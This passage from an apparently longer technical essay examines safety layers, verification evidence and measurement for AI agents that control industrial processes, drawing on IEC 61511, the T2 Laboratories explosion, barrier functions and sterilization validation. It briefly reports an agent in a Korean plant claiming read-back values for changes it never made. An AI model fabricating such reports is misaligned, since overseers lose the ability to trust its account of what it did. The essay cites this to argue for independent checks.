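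### What IEC 61511 requires

The process industries faced a similar question about their safety instrumented systems, and their answer is in IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its main requirements are in Part 1, edition 2.1, which combines the 2016 edition with an amendment (IEC, 2017). This edition is still current, since the February 2026 pack of the whole series includes it (IEC, 2026).

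The standard lets a plant run production on a control system that does not meet the safety requirements, as long as the plant keeps that system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions. Another clause covers common-cause failures, in which one event, such as the loss of a power supply, disables several protections at once.

A plant may also want to count its control system as one of its protections. Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, discusses when this is justified and how much credit to give it. For an ordinary control system, the standard allows a claimed risk reduction of at most a factor of ten. A process check that runs in ordinary plant software should presumably get no more credit than that.

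A safety system can be independent of the control system without using separate hardware. A presentation by the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes a range of designs, from most to least separated. Air-gapped systems have no connection between control and safety. Integrated systems, which are increasingly common, share a network and often an engineer's workstation. In combined systems, which few plants have, one logic solver (the computer that makes the decisions) performs both functions, sometimes on separate processors. Even combined systems come with independent certification to IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based.

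This edition predates agents built on language models, so it applies to an agent's safety layer only by analogy. By that analogy, the agent and the model it plans with belong on the control side.

The standard does allow process knowledge in safety systems. It requires a hazard and risk assessment of the process, and the results determine what the safety system must do. IEC also permits using the standard for non-safety purposes, such as protecting assets. The standard is stricter about the form the knowledge takes. Its programming rules cover fixed and limited languages, such as diagrams that connect standard blocks. It refers anyone who uses a full programming language, for example to write a drying simulator in Python, to a part of IEC 61508.

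IEC 61511 supports keeping the equipment that stops a process independent of the equipment that runs it, but it does not support designing a safety system without regard to the chemistry.

### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

The arguments for separation are most persuasive when a bad result is only waste. In some processes the bad result is itself the hazard, so a safety layer that protects only the machine misses the main danger. *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (Koelemij, 2026) makes a related distinction between protecting the AI and protecting the process.

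T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a reactor of about 9,300 litres. The operator began each batch by heating a mixture containing sodium metal and the solvent diglyme. The sodium melted at about 99 °C and reacted with another ingredient, giving off heat. Under the written procedure, the operator turned the heating off at about 149 °C and started cooling at about 182 °C. The control system then let city water into a jacket around the reactor, where the water removed heat by boiling.

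On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the temperature kept rising after cooling should have begun. The operator sent for the owners to report a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. The explosion killed four people and injured 32.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) identifies insufficient cooling as the only credible cause of the accident. A single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have stopped the cooling, and the plant had no backup water supply immediately available. The investigators found no evidence of operator error or a control-system malfunction. An AI agent could probably have sent the same commands and passed every check on permissions, ranges and machine interlocks.

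Laboratory tests of the recipe showed two reactions. The intended one occurred at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium began to react with the solvent, far more violently. In a sealed test cell, this second reaction raised the pressure by about 2,200 bar per minute.

To protect against high pressure, the reactor had a rupture disk, which bursts at a set pressure and opens a vent. The disk was set at 28 bar, well below the vessel's rated 41 bar, but at the rate in the tests, the pressure would climb from 28 to 41 bar in about 0.4 seconds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a relief device of any size set at 28 bar was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun.

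### Turning chemistry into a trip

Defenders of separation can reply that the chemistry belongs in the hazard analysis. Engineers study the reaction before production starts and use what they learn to set a trip, which is an automatic action triggered when a temperature or pressure crosses a threshold. The safety system then compares a sensor reading with that threshold and doesn't need a simulator.

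A rupture disk contains no model of the reaction, so all the process knowledge is in the choice of its set pressure. T2's disk was set at 28 bar. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the same disk set at about 5 bar would probably have opened during the first reaction. Some of the ingredients and the solvent would have boiled off through the vent, removing heat and leaving less material to react. The procedure held the reactor at about 3.4 bar, so the lower setting would still have been above the normal pressure.

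This reply fails if nobody has the necessary knowledge. One of T2's owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported that they never went above 193 °C, six degrees below the point where the second reaction took over. A simulator fitted to those batches would have left out the second reaction too. There were warnings in production, where the first, fifth and tenth batches all became hotter than expected and the fifth ran out of control. The case is therefore better evidence for thorough hazard analysis than for a process model in the safety layer.

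A trip can also become outdated. In 2005 T2 increased the batch size by a third, so the same cooling jacket had to remove about a third more heat. An agent that invents recipes could make such changes every day. Its safety layer would have to restrict it to recipes and quantities that the hazard analysis covers, or require a new analysis before it used any others.

In other cases the sensor reading looks normal while the danger builds up. Suppose a pump slowly feeds an ingredient into a reactor held at 60 °C. If the ingredient reacts on arrival, little of it accumulates. If the reaction is slow to start, much of the feed remains unreacted and can react all at once later. Chemical engineers estimate the temperature the mixture could then reach without cooling as

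*T*<sub>max</sub> = *T* + *x* Δ*T*,

where *T* is the present temperature, *x* is the unreacted share and Δ*T* is the rise if the whole charge reacted. With Δ*T* = 150 °C, an unreacted share of 10% gives 75 °C and a share of 60% gives 150 °C. The thermometer shows 60 °C in both cases. If the mixture decomposes at 130 °C, only the second is dangerous, and no temperature trip can distinguish them at that moment.

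Simple interlocks can often prevent unreacted material from building up in a reactor, for instance by stopping the feed when the stirrer stops or the reactor is too cold. Where interlocks aren't enough, the safety system has to estimate how much unreacted material is present from the amount fed and the heat removed. That calculation is a process model, though a small one that engineers can test.

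Finally, a trip helps only if the action it triggers can stop the hazard. T2's heating was probably off long before the explosion, so a trip that switched it off would have achieved nothing. A temperature trip would have needed a way to stop the reaction, such as its own water supply or a vent, and enough time to use it.

### Control barrier functions

Control theory offers a way to put a process model into the safety check. A control barrier function is a formula for how far a system is from leaving a safe region. A filter built on it adjusts any command that would bring the system to the edge of that region too quickly.

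Let *x* be the state of the process and *u* the command, and suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. Here *f* describes what the process does by itself and *g* describes the effect of the command. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

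The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe region but not at the edge, so a system that starts inside the region stays there. When a request breaks the condition, the filter usually substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. The condition contains both *f* and *g*, so the filter needs a model of the dynamics to evaluate it.

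An invented reactor makes this concrete. Its temperature *T* must stay below 190 °C. The reaction heats it by 4 °C per minute, and the cooling valve, fully open, removes 10 °C per minute. With the valve open by a fraction *u*, the temperature changes by 4 − 10*u* degrees per minute. Let *h* = 190 − *T* and *α*(*h*) = 0.1*h*. The condition then becomes

4 − 10*u* ≤ 0.1(190 − *T*).

At 180 °C the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute, so the valve opening *u* must be at least 0.3. If the agent asks for 0.1, the filter opens the valve to 0.3. As the temperature approaches 190 °C, the required opening rises to 0.4 and the warming stops.

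Now suppose scale has built up in the jacket and halved the cooling, but the filter still uses the old value. At 180 °C it opens the valve to 30% and predicts a rise of 1 °C per minute, while the real rise is 2.5 °C per minute. The reactor passes 190 °C after about four and a half minutes with the valve only 40% open. The filter calculated that every command was safe, but its guarantee applied only to the modelled reactor, which no longer matched the real one.

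Engineers can allow for such errors by designing for the worst case. If they design the filter for a jacket that may have lost half its cooling, it requires *u* = 0.6 at 180 °C. That keeps the scaled reactor below the limit but makes a clean one cool down, which may slow the reaction and spoil the batch. A margin also covers only the errors that the engineers expected. If the cooling water fails completely, no valve position satisfies the filter's safety condition.

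A fixed trip on the same reactor would depend on the same physics, because whoever chooses the threshold has to know how fast the reactor heats and cools. But the trip requires the process model only once, during a review that can take months, while a barrier function uses it for every command.

### Testing recovery plans in a simulator

Some designers have put more physics into the checks on an agent's plans. *From Detection to Action* describes agents that respond to faults in process plants. A language model proposes a recovery plan, and a simulation runs it with the fault included. Deterministic code then checks the simulated result. The plan must not violate any interlock and must stay inside the operating envelope, the permitted range of conditions. It must also be dynamically feasible, meaning that the valves and pumps can respond fast enough to bring the plant to the intended state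 in time. If the plan fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. If no plan passes in time, a fallback takes over.

The test used two simulated plants: a set of mixing tanks with five kinds of fault and a cooled reactor with three. It ran each model ten times on each kind of fault.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks, all five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
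| Reactor, all three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper reports totals of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing tanks, but its five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten runs for each model may have been fault-free trials.

On the reactor, a run counted as a failure whenever the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept operating. Most failures therefore occurred because the language model didn't find an acceptable plan, rather than because the check missed a bad one. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed two corrections before its plan passed, which suggests that the check's feedback was useful. In the same test, GPT-4o-mini never recovered after its first plan failed.

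The test used a simulated plant, so the results don't show how often a plan that passes the check would fail on real equipment. The knowledge given to the language model and the simulation used to check its plans also come from the same digital twin, a software counterpart of the plant, so an error in the twin could cause errors in both. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that its twin can test plans only against faults that somebody has already modelled, and that a mismatch between the twin and the real plant would call for safety margins or continual recalibration.

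Speed also matters. Runs with GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds on the mixing tanks and 52 seconds on the reactor, which is fast enough for many slow faults but not for the last stage at T2.

### Checking a plan against the plant's drawings

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses more limited physical knowledge. In its Autonomous Action Execution (AAE) framework, the language model only observes the plant and proposes actions, while deterministic software verifies and executes them. The verification relies on the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows how the plant's pipes, valves and sensors connect and gives each device a tag.

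The software follows the connections in the drawing and checks that the named device exists and that something can actuate it, so a proposal to open a thermometer would fail. It also checks that the proposal fits the device's fail state, the position a valve takes when it loses power or air, and checks for effects on downstream equipment. Each scenario has a separate list of forbidden actions.

Schall tested the checks on 43 proposals written for the purpose, and the checks caught every error of the kinds they cover. He also ran language models 50 times on synthetic plant scenarios, three of which came from a standard benchmark, the Tennessee Eastman Process. Depending on the scenario, the models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs. The checks again caught every invalid proposal in the covered categories.

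The range from 10% to 70% is strong evidence that such proposals need checking. The perfect score is weaker evidence about safety because, like the zero in the synchrotron's motor tests, it covers only errors that somebody had already written rules for.

A check that searches a plant drawing avoids most of the objections to a process model in the safety layer. The drawing changes only when somebody alters the plant, and engineers can test the search exhaustively. The drawing also contains much less process knowledge than a process model. It shows that a valve feeds a reactor, but not how hot the reactor will get when the valve opens.

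### A critic for machining corrections

MAKA (multi-agent knowledge analysis), the system built by Hoang and colleagues, proposes corrections for milling titanium rotor blades. The researchers machined 16 blades and scanned them to find where the surfaces differed from the design. For each measured location, MAKA predicts the error on blade number *n* as

*p* + *c* + *b*(*n* − 1),

where *p* is the simulated error in the tool's path, *c* is a constant error and *b* is the drift from one blade to the next. It then calculates a correction. Because the tool is tilted by 25°, a correction of 0.070 mm along its axis becomes a change of 0.063 mm in the tool-length setting and 0.030 mm in the radius setting.

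A program called the critic reviews each recommendation. It checks that every number comes from a calculation tool, that every cited machining rule comes from the retrieved literature, and that every correction has the right sign and stays below a maximum size. The critic can accept the recommendation, return it for revision or refer it to a person. After a set number of failed revisions, it must refer it to a person. A person approves every recommendation before anyone uses it.

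The tests mainly measured how well the system chose its calculations. On 75 questions, MAKA called the right tools in the right order up to 87.5 percentage points more often than a single model with the same tools. In another test, the researchers deleted some of the hints about which tools each question needed. Across 450 pairs of trials, the critic raised the average score for tool selection from 0.29 to 0.67, where 1 means selecting exactly the required tools. It restored every missing tool in 61% of the trials with deleted hints.

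These are large improvements, but they don't measure how often the critic would stop a harmful correction. Measuring that would require a set of plausible but wrong corrections. In simulation, MAKA's recommendations reduced the predicted error from roughly 0.25 mm to about 0.025 mm over most of the blade. Hoang and colleagues do not claim to have shown this on a machined part.

The simulation predicted the greatest bending at the blade's tip and leading edge, where the scans also found large errors, but the researchers treat it as a guide to direction and don't expect its values to match the scans point by point. A safety layer could use a model of that quality to identify where to be careful, but not to set a precise limit.

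### A separate check that can hold a job

An intermediate design gives the process model some power without putting it in charge of safety. A separate process check examines the job and can hold it for a person to review, but it can never relax a limit. In the earlier notation, *V*(*m*) is the set of commands that pass the safety layer. If *Ĝ* is the set that the process model predicts will turn out well, the machine runs only commands in

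*V*(*m*) ∩ *Ĝ*.

Every command in this set is also in *V*(*m*), so a wrong process model cannot get an invalid command past the safety layer. It can pass a bad job that the safety layer would have accepted anyway, or hold a good one. Engineers can therefore update the model after every batch without retesting the temperature ceiling, provided the two checks don't share code or settings.

Holding a job can cause harm. Once T2's sodium had melted, the reaction produced its own heat, and a check that held a command for more cooling would have made matters worse. The process check should therefore examine a dangerous job before it starts. Commands that hazard analysis has identified as protective, such as opening a cooling valve, should bypass the check.

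In the Korean plant, the safety layer refused several commands that followed sound process advice. A refusal message should also show the agent whether its command was blocked by a fixed limit or by a prediction that a person may overrule. A person should be able to release a process hold from the control screen, with the reason recorded, but this should not affect the safety layer.

For hazards like T2's, the safety system still needs its own trip, sensor and means of stopping the reaction, even with a process check. The three systems above provide no comparison between a separate process check and a combined layer, so the case for this design rests on the logic of the intersection and the arguments for separation.

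Software at one X-ray beamline, an experimental station that uses a synchrotron's beam, has a simple check of this kind. Users type requests in Korean, English or Japanese, and a language model turns them into calls to 47 registered functions. Ordinary code then checks the function names, the X-ray energy and whether the calls follow the rules for motors and scans. Even if the calls pass these checks, a final gate blocks every measurement until the user confirms that a sample is mounted and aligned.

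A gate like this might have prevented the sputtering run on an empty holder, if the operator had looked before answering. It requires no physics, but it depends on the person's attention, and someone who answers the same question 50 times a day may stop looking. A sensor on the holder would be more reliable. Even with a sensor, a person should still be able to release the hold, because scientists sometimes deliberately run an empty holder to measure the background signal.

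## What counts as evidence of the physical outcome

A process check only predicts how a job will turn out, so after the run someone has to establish what happened to the material. By then an agent usually has return messages, logs and sensor readings, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

### Five claims about one command

Suppose the granules arrive damper than usual, and the agent raises the dryer's air setpoint from 60 to 65 °C. A report from the agent that the command worked could then mean any of five things.

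| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The PLC accepted the command | An acknowledgement | The dryer is in local mode, where the PLC takes setpoints only from the front panel and ignores the agent's |
| The PLC executed the command | A log entry for the write | The next recipe step starts a moment later and changes the setpoint back to 60 |
| The setting reads back correctly | The PLC returns 65 | The heater was already at full power and cannot warm the air any further |
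| The physical variable moved | The air thermometer rises to 65 °C | The granules at the bottom of a deep tray still hold 4% water |
| The product meets its specification | Samples contain about 2% water | Nobody sampled the wet tray |

The last column of each row describes a case where that row's claim is true but the next row's claim is false. The final row has no next claim, but its evidence can still be incomplete.

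Only the moisture result can show that the batch is good. The weaker evidence is still worth keeping because it helps locate a fault. If the granules are wet and the air never got above 60 °C, the agent should look at the heater or the setpoint. If the air did reach 65 °C, the drying time or the tray depth is a more likely cause.

### What a success flag reports

Every call in IndustriConnect, the set of adapters by Xavier and colleagues, returns a message with the same four fields: a success flag, the data, any error, and details such as timing. The flag indicates whether the action reached the expected protocol outcome, meaning that the messages were exchanged correctly.

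How much a successful call proves depends on the protocol. MQTT, a common messaging standard, sends each message to a broker, which forwards it to any subscribed devices. A successful send shows at most that the broker received the message, and there may be no subscribers. In Modbus, a normal reply to a write comes from the device itself and confirms that it carried out the write. A second call can then read the register back.

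The benchmark by Xavier and colleagues includes tasks that write a value and read it back. For Modbus, the value was 40 plus the repetition number, so a value left over from the previous run could not be mistaken for the new one. These tasks belong to a set of 16, each repeated 30 times, and all 480 runs succeeded.

The benchmark ran the adapters against software stand-ins on one computer, using fixed sequences of calls with no language model choosing them. Writing a Modbus register and reading it back typically took 2.7 milliseconds. The stand-in updates its simulated temperatures once a second, so the read-back would usually arrive before a simulated heater could change the temperature. The benchmark is good evidence that the adapters report protocol outcomes correctly, but it doesn't test whether a physical variable changes.

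An agent's own statement is weaker evidence than the flag. In the Korean plant, Joo and Kim found an agent reporting read-back values for changes it had never made. A read-back should therefore count only if it appears in the software's log of calls.

### A saved file with an unchanged dimension

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for agents that work on engineering files. Such an agent might change a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, simulate the new version and then make it the company's official design.

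The running example is a cold plate, a metal plate with coolant channels that keeps a battery from overheating. The existing design has eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide. At the normal coolant flow, a simplified calculation gives a maximum temperature of 43.2 °C and a pressure drop of 98 kPa. The limits are 40 °C and 45 kPa. The agent proposes twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide, and the same calculation gives 39.4 °C and 40.4 kPa.

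In one invented failure that the paper describes, the agent saves the new design and the CAD software reports success, but the channels in the file are still 1.5 mm wide. To catch the error, a program has to open the saved file and read the width from it. Under the framework, the agent's own report cannot replace this check, and a width calculated from the requested settings does not count as an independent measurement of the geometry.

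Even with the right file, the simulation may load the old geometry, run to the end and produce a well-formed report about the wrong plate. Two reports also don't confirm each other if both are based on the same faulty mesh, the grid of small cells on which the simulator calculates.

A missing success message can also be misleading, because a tool may finish a job and its acknowledgement may then be lost. If the agent tries again, the tool may do the job twice. Repeating a setpoint of 65 °C does no harm, but repeating an instruction to add 2 kg of binder to a mixer will spoil the batch. Wang and colleagues therefore require the agent to look up the existing job before it submits another.

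### Complete evidence and a failing verdict

The framework also separates evidence coverage from engineering judgment. Coverage is complete when there is applicable evidence for every required condition. The judgment can be pass, fail or unknown. In one test with OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid flow simulator, coverage was complete but the judgment was a fail, so an agent that took a full set of results as a sign of success would have been wrong. Missing evidence doesn't by itself prove that a product has failed, and the judgment may have to stay unknown.

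Wang and colleagues combine the individual findings with three rules:

- A confirmed violation gives a negative result, even if other facts are missing.
- If there is no confirmed violation but a required fact is missing, the result is unresolved.
- The result is positive only if neither applies and the list of required checks is itself complete.

Without the condition on the list, a product with no checks would pass because it has no violations and no missing facts. If the requirements for the cold plate cover both channel width and the diameter of the mounting holes, a correct width alone is not enough for a positive result. On the dryer, one tray at 5% moisture fails the batch, regardless of the other trays. If every sampled tray is at 2% but nobody has sampled the deep ones, the result is unresolved.

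The prototypes did not always follow these rules. Tests showed that the software had left out some mandatory checks and discarded some negative findings when passing information between modules. The researchers fixed the faults they found but do not claim that the prototypes now enforce the rules everywhere.

They also report 0 hazardous commits out of 29, where a commit is the step that makes a change official. They say this measures "closed-set specification conformance, not a safety probability". Estimating a probability would require cases that represent the agent's future work, with each hazard about as common as in practice. A closed test set contains only the hazards that somebody thought to include. Even 29 cases drawn at random from real work would be weak evidence, because if 10% of all cases ended in a hazardous commit, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 29.

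The experiments used CAD files, simulations and databases, not running machines. The framework does not cover physical safety certification. A positive result means a design on file meets its stated criteria. Anyone who machines the cold plate would still have to measure the metal part and test how well it cools.

### Independent measurements

Evidence about a physical product should be able to reveal a failure even when every log looks normal, so it has to include a measurement that doesn't pass through the agent. If the agent types the moisture result into the batch record, the record is no more reliable than the agent's other statements. The moisture analyser should write its result directly to the record, and the agent should read it there.

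The measurement also has to be independent of the sensor that steers the process. Let *x* be the true air temperature and *b* the thermometer's error, so that the reading is *r* = *x* + *b*. The controller adjusts the heater until the reading equals the setpoint *s*. The air then settles at

*x* = *s* − *b*,

while the thermometer reads *s* whatever the error is. With a setpoint of 60 °C and a thermometer that reads 5 degrees low, the air is at 65 °C and the log shows a steady 60 °C. A perfect thermometer would produce the same log. The heater's power may give a clue, because hotter air takes more energy to maintain, but a second thermometer is a more direct test. It should not share the first one's likely faults, as it might if a technician had adjusted both against the same bad reference.

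### A drifting sensor in a simulated timber kiln

A test at RISE, a Swedish research institute, shows how an agent can miss such an error. According to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill. They had to diagnose faults and could request actions within set limits. The humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, and none of the tested models identified the fault. The wrong readings led to timber damage in the simulation, but no alarm went off.

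Kilns control humidity because wood shrinks as it dries. If the surface dries much faster than the inside, the surface shrinks around a core that is still wet and may crack. Suppose a kiln's humidity sensor reads 70% when the true humidity is 60%. A controller that relies on this sensor will keep the air too dry while the log shows the intended value. A high or low humidity alarm that uses the same sensor will not go off.

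The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate or rank the models. It also doesn't list the other readings the agents received. If none of those readings depended on the true humidity, the result is weak evidence about the models' reasoning, because even a perfect model would have lacked the necessary information. But if the agents could see the timber's weight, for instance, they could have noticed that it was drying too fast. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, similarly says in the article that an agent is limited by the information its tools give it.

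RISE is working on descriptions to accompany industrial data. They would state what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and its plausible range. A reading of 50 °C can be normal in a timber kiln but indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. These descriptions should help catch misread units and impossible values. They may not help catch slow drift, because a humidity reading can be ten points wrong and still be plausible. Using a second sensor or weighing a few boards would be a better check for drift.

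The kiln test is part of OTTO, a RISE-led project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT systems. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* lists the project as running from April 2026 to April 2029.

### Calibration and coverage

To calibrate an instrument, a technician compares it with a reference whose value is known more accurately and records the difference. The result holds for the range of values tested and becomes less reliable with time. It also covers only what the instrument measures directly. Standard weights can show that the balance in a moisture analyser weighs correctly, but if the granules contain leftover alcohol as well as water, heating drives off both and the analyser overstates the moisture.

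Some plants use an AI model to estimate quality when the laboratory test is slow. Olle Penttinen of RISE thinks such models need validation just as measuring instruments need calibration, and that their users should analyse how different factors affect the total uncertainty. Until someone compares the estimates with laboratory results, they are predictions from a process model and can't verify the outcome.

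Coverage means measuring the properties and places in which the product could be wrong. For example, the total thickness of the sputtered mirrors partly hid errors in the individual layers, which X-ray reflectivity revealed.

Sampling raises the same problem. If one tray in a batch of ten is wet, an operator who tests three at random has a 70% chance of missing it. Testing more trays would lower that chance, as would including the deepest tray if the operator knows that deep trays dry slowly, but a more accurate analyser would not change it.

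### Guard bands

Even a well-calibrated instrument leaves some doubt about the true value. Suppose a shaft's diameter is allowed to differ from the intended value by up to 0.10 mm in either direction, and the gauge has an uncertainty of 0.04 mm. Engineers usually state uncertainty at about 95% confidence, so the true deviation should lie within 0.04 mm of the reading about 95 times in 100. A reading of +0.08 mm is within tolerance, but the true deviation could plausibly be anywhere from +0.04 to +0.12 mm, so the shaft may be too large.

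A guard band deals with this by making the acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance. If *T* is the tolerance and *U* the uncertainty, the workshop accepts a part only if its reading is within

±(*T* − *U*) = ±(0.10 − 0.04) = ±0.06 mm.

Likewise, the workshop can be confident that a part is bad only if the reading is beyond 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 mm. Readings in between are unresolved, like the "unknown" judgment in the cold-plate framework. The table shows the chance that the shaft is really out of tolerance, assuming the gauge's errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the part.

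| Reading (mm) | Chance that the part is out of tolerance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | 2% | accept |
| +0.08 | 16% | unresolved |
| +0.10 | 50% | unresolved |
| +0.12 | 84% | unresolved |
| +0.15 | 99% | reject |

With a guard band, a workshop that can't resolve the middle cases normally holds or scraps those parts, including some good ones. If the deviations of its shafts are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, about 95% are within tolerance, but only about 73% give readings within ±0.06 mm. A gauge with half the uncertainty would allow a limit of ±0.08 mm and raise that share to about 88%.

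Averaging several readings can also reduce the uncertainty, but only the random part. Averaging four readings halves the random error, but if the gauge always reads 0.03 mm low, the average will also be 0.03 mm low.

An agent that may repeat a measurement needs a rule for when to stop. If a shaft is 0.12 mm too large and there is no guard band, each reading has a 16% chance of falling inside the tolerance. An agent that measures up to five times and stops at the first pass will accept the shaft about 58% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. With the guard band, the figure is below 1%. Even so, somebody should fix the number of readings in advance and require the agent to report all of them.

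### Sterilization and welds

Some properties are impossible to check on the product that will be used. To measure the strength of a spot weld directly, a technician has to pull it apart. X-rays and ultrasound can find many flaws without damage, but they don't measure strength. A sterility test requires opening the package, after which the item inside can't be sold as sterile.

Testing a sample and using the rest works only for modest requirements. If a workshop pulls apart 59 randomly chosen welds and all of them hold, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of its welds are bad. For sterile medical devices, the usual target is at most a one-in-a-million chance that an item carries a living microorganism. A manufacturer would have to test about three million finished items with no failures to show that.

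Manufacturers therefore validate the process. Before they sell anything made with it, they establish by experiment that the process gives acceptable results when it runs within stated settings. This works for steam sterilization because heat kills microorganisms at a predictable rate. If *N*₀ spores are present at the start, the average number left after *t* minutes is

*N* = *N*₀ × 10<sup>−*t*/*D*</sup>,

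where *D* is the time it takes to kill 90% of them. Suppose an item carries a million spores and *D* is 1.5 minutes at 121 °C. After 18 minutes, the number has fallen by twelve factors of ten, to an average of one spore per million items. Nobody can confirm such a number by counting. After six minutes, however, about 100 spores should remain on each item, which a laboratory can count. Engineers measure the death rate in short runs like this and use the formula to calculate the full exposure.

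The calculation applies only if the steam reaches every surface. Trapped air in a long, narrow tube might keep the inside at 118 °C while the chamber's thermometer shows 121 °C. For typical heat-resistant spores, a drop of three degrees roughly doubles *D*, here to three minutes. The same 18-minute cycle then leaves about one living spore in each tube. Engineers therefore place thermometers and test spores in the parts of the load that are hardest to heat. If someone later packs the chamber more tightly or adds a longer tube, the validation may no longer apply.

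### Rules on validation for medical devices

ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical-device manufacturing, requires manufacturers to validate a process when they cannot verify its output by later monitoring or measurement, or when they do not, so that defects would appear only in use. The second condition matters for automated production because a manufacturer can't avoid validation by choosing not to inspect the output.

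Under the 2016 edition, the manufacturer must qualify the equipment and staff, set acceptance criteria, keep records, define when to validate again and approve changes to the process. It must validate software used in production before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort in proportion to the risk. For sterile devices, it must also record the sterilization settings for every batch.

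The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied the same requirements since 2 February 2026, when its Quality Management System Regulation took effect. This regulation makes the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 part of US law for device manufacturers. The regulation it replaced had its own clause on validating processes whose results later inspection and testing cannot fully verify.

Many manufacturers validate the process in three stages. They first confirm that the equipment is correctly installed. They then run the process at the limits of its permitted settings, for example at the lowest temperature and shortest time, to show that the product is still acceptable. Finally, they make several batches under normal production conditions to show that the results are consistent.

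ISO 13485 predates agents built on language models, but its requirements restrict what an agent could do. An agent could start a validated 18-minute cycle, but it could not shorten the cycle to 15 minutes for a small load unless the validation covered that setting. Even if the sterilizer permitted 15 minutes and the agent's reasoning were correct, the manufacturer would first have to approve the change and show that the shorter cycle works. The validated settings can therefore serve as fixed limits in the safety layer. An agent that chooses settings within those limits probably also counts as production software, so changing its language model or prompt could require another validation.

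After a sterilization process is validated, the record of temperature and time largely replaces product inspection, so a thermometer error can lead to the release of a whole load of unsterile devices. Large steam sterilizers therefore commonly use one temperature sensor to control the cycle and a separate one to record it.

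## Using measurements to correct the next action

Measurement feedback means using a measured outcome to change the process model or the next command. For example, if a batch of granules fails because it comes out at 3% water instead of the 2% the drying curve predicted, the agent can correct the curve and dry the next batch for longer. Chip factories have used measurement feedback since the 1990s, with conventional software running the process, and their engineers have worked out much of what can go wrong.

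### Run-to-run control

Machines make chips by depositing, etching and polishing one layer after another on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. *The stability and performance of the EWMA and double-EWMA run-to-run controllers* explains that factories can't measure a chip's important qualities while a machine is working on it. They measure them afterwards, so they can use the results only to adjust the settings for later runs. Engineers call this adjustment run-to-run control.

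The machine runs a recipe, and an instrument measures the result. Software then updates the process model and works backwards from the target to the next recipe. For a deposited film, the measured rate is the thickness divided by the time, and the update is

new rate = *λ* × measured rate + (1 − *λ*) × old rate.

The next deposition time is the target thickness divided by the new rate. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest measurement counts. The method is called an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) because older measurements count for progressively less. With *λ* = 0.5, the latest measurement counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating* (Wang and He, 2008) lists deposition, etching and polishing among the processes whose controllers update a rate like this.

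Suppose an agent has to deposit 10 nm and estimates the rate at 0.050 nm/s, but the true rate is 0.040 nm/s. With *λ* = 0.5 and perfect measurements, the first four runs go as follows.

| Run | Believed rate (nm/s) | Time (s) | Film (nm) | Updated rate (nm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 200 | 8.0 | 0.0450 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | 222 | 8.9 | 0.0425 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 235 | 9.4 | 0.0413 |
| 4 | 0.0413 | 242 | 9.7 | 0.0406 |

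The error halves with each update, and the time approaches the correct 250 seconds. If the safety layer permits any time from 10 to 600 seconds, it accepts all four commands, including the one that produced a film 20% too thin, so only the thickness measurement reveals the error.

### How much to trust the latest measurement

With *λ* = 1, the agent replaces the old rate with the measured one. Its second run lasts 250 seconds and gives exactly 10 nm. If films must be within 0.4 nm of the target to pass, the agent wastes one film with *λ* = 1 and three with *λ* = 0.5.

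The disadvantage appears when a measurement is wrong. Suppose the agent already has the correct rate and makes a 10 nm film, but the gauge reads 10.5 nm, which is 5% too high. With *λ* = 1, the agent's rate estimate rises to 0.042 nm/s, the next run lasts 238 seconds, and the film is 9.5 nm thick and fails. With *λ* = 0.5, the next run lasts 244 seconds and the film passes at 9.8 nm. The lower weight makes the error smaller but spreads it over several films, each closer to the target than the last.

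Random variation in the process has a similar effect. If the process is otherwise steady, a formula by Wang and He implies that run-to-run correction multiplies the variance of the results by 2/(2 − *λ*). If the true rate varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2%, about 5% of films would miss the 0.4 nm tolerance at a fixed, correct setting. Correcting after every run raises that to about 8% with *λ* = 0.5 and 16% with *λ* = 1. Each correction responds to a fluctuation that has gone by the next run, so making no correction is best when the variation is purely random.

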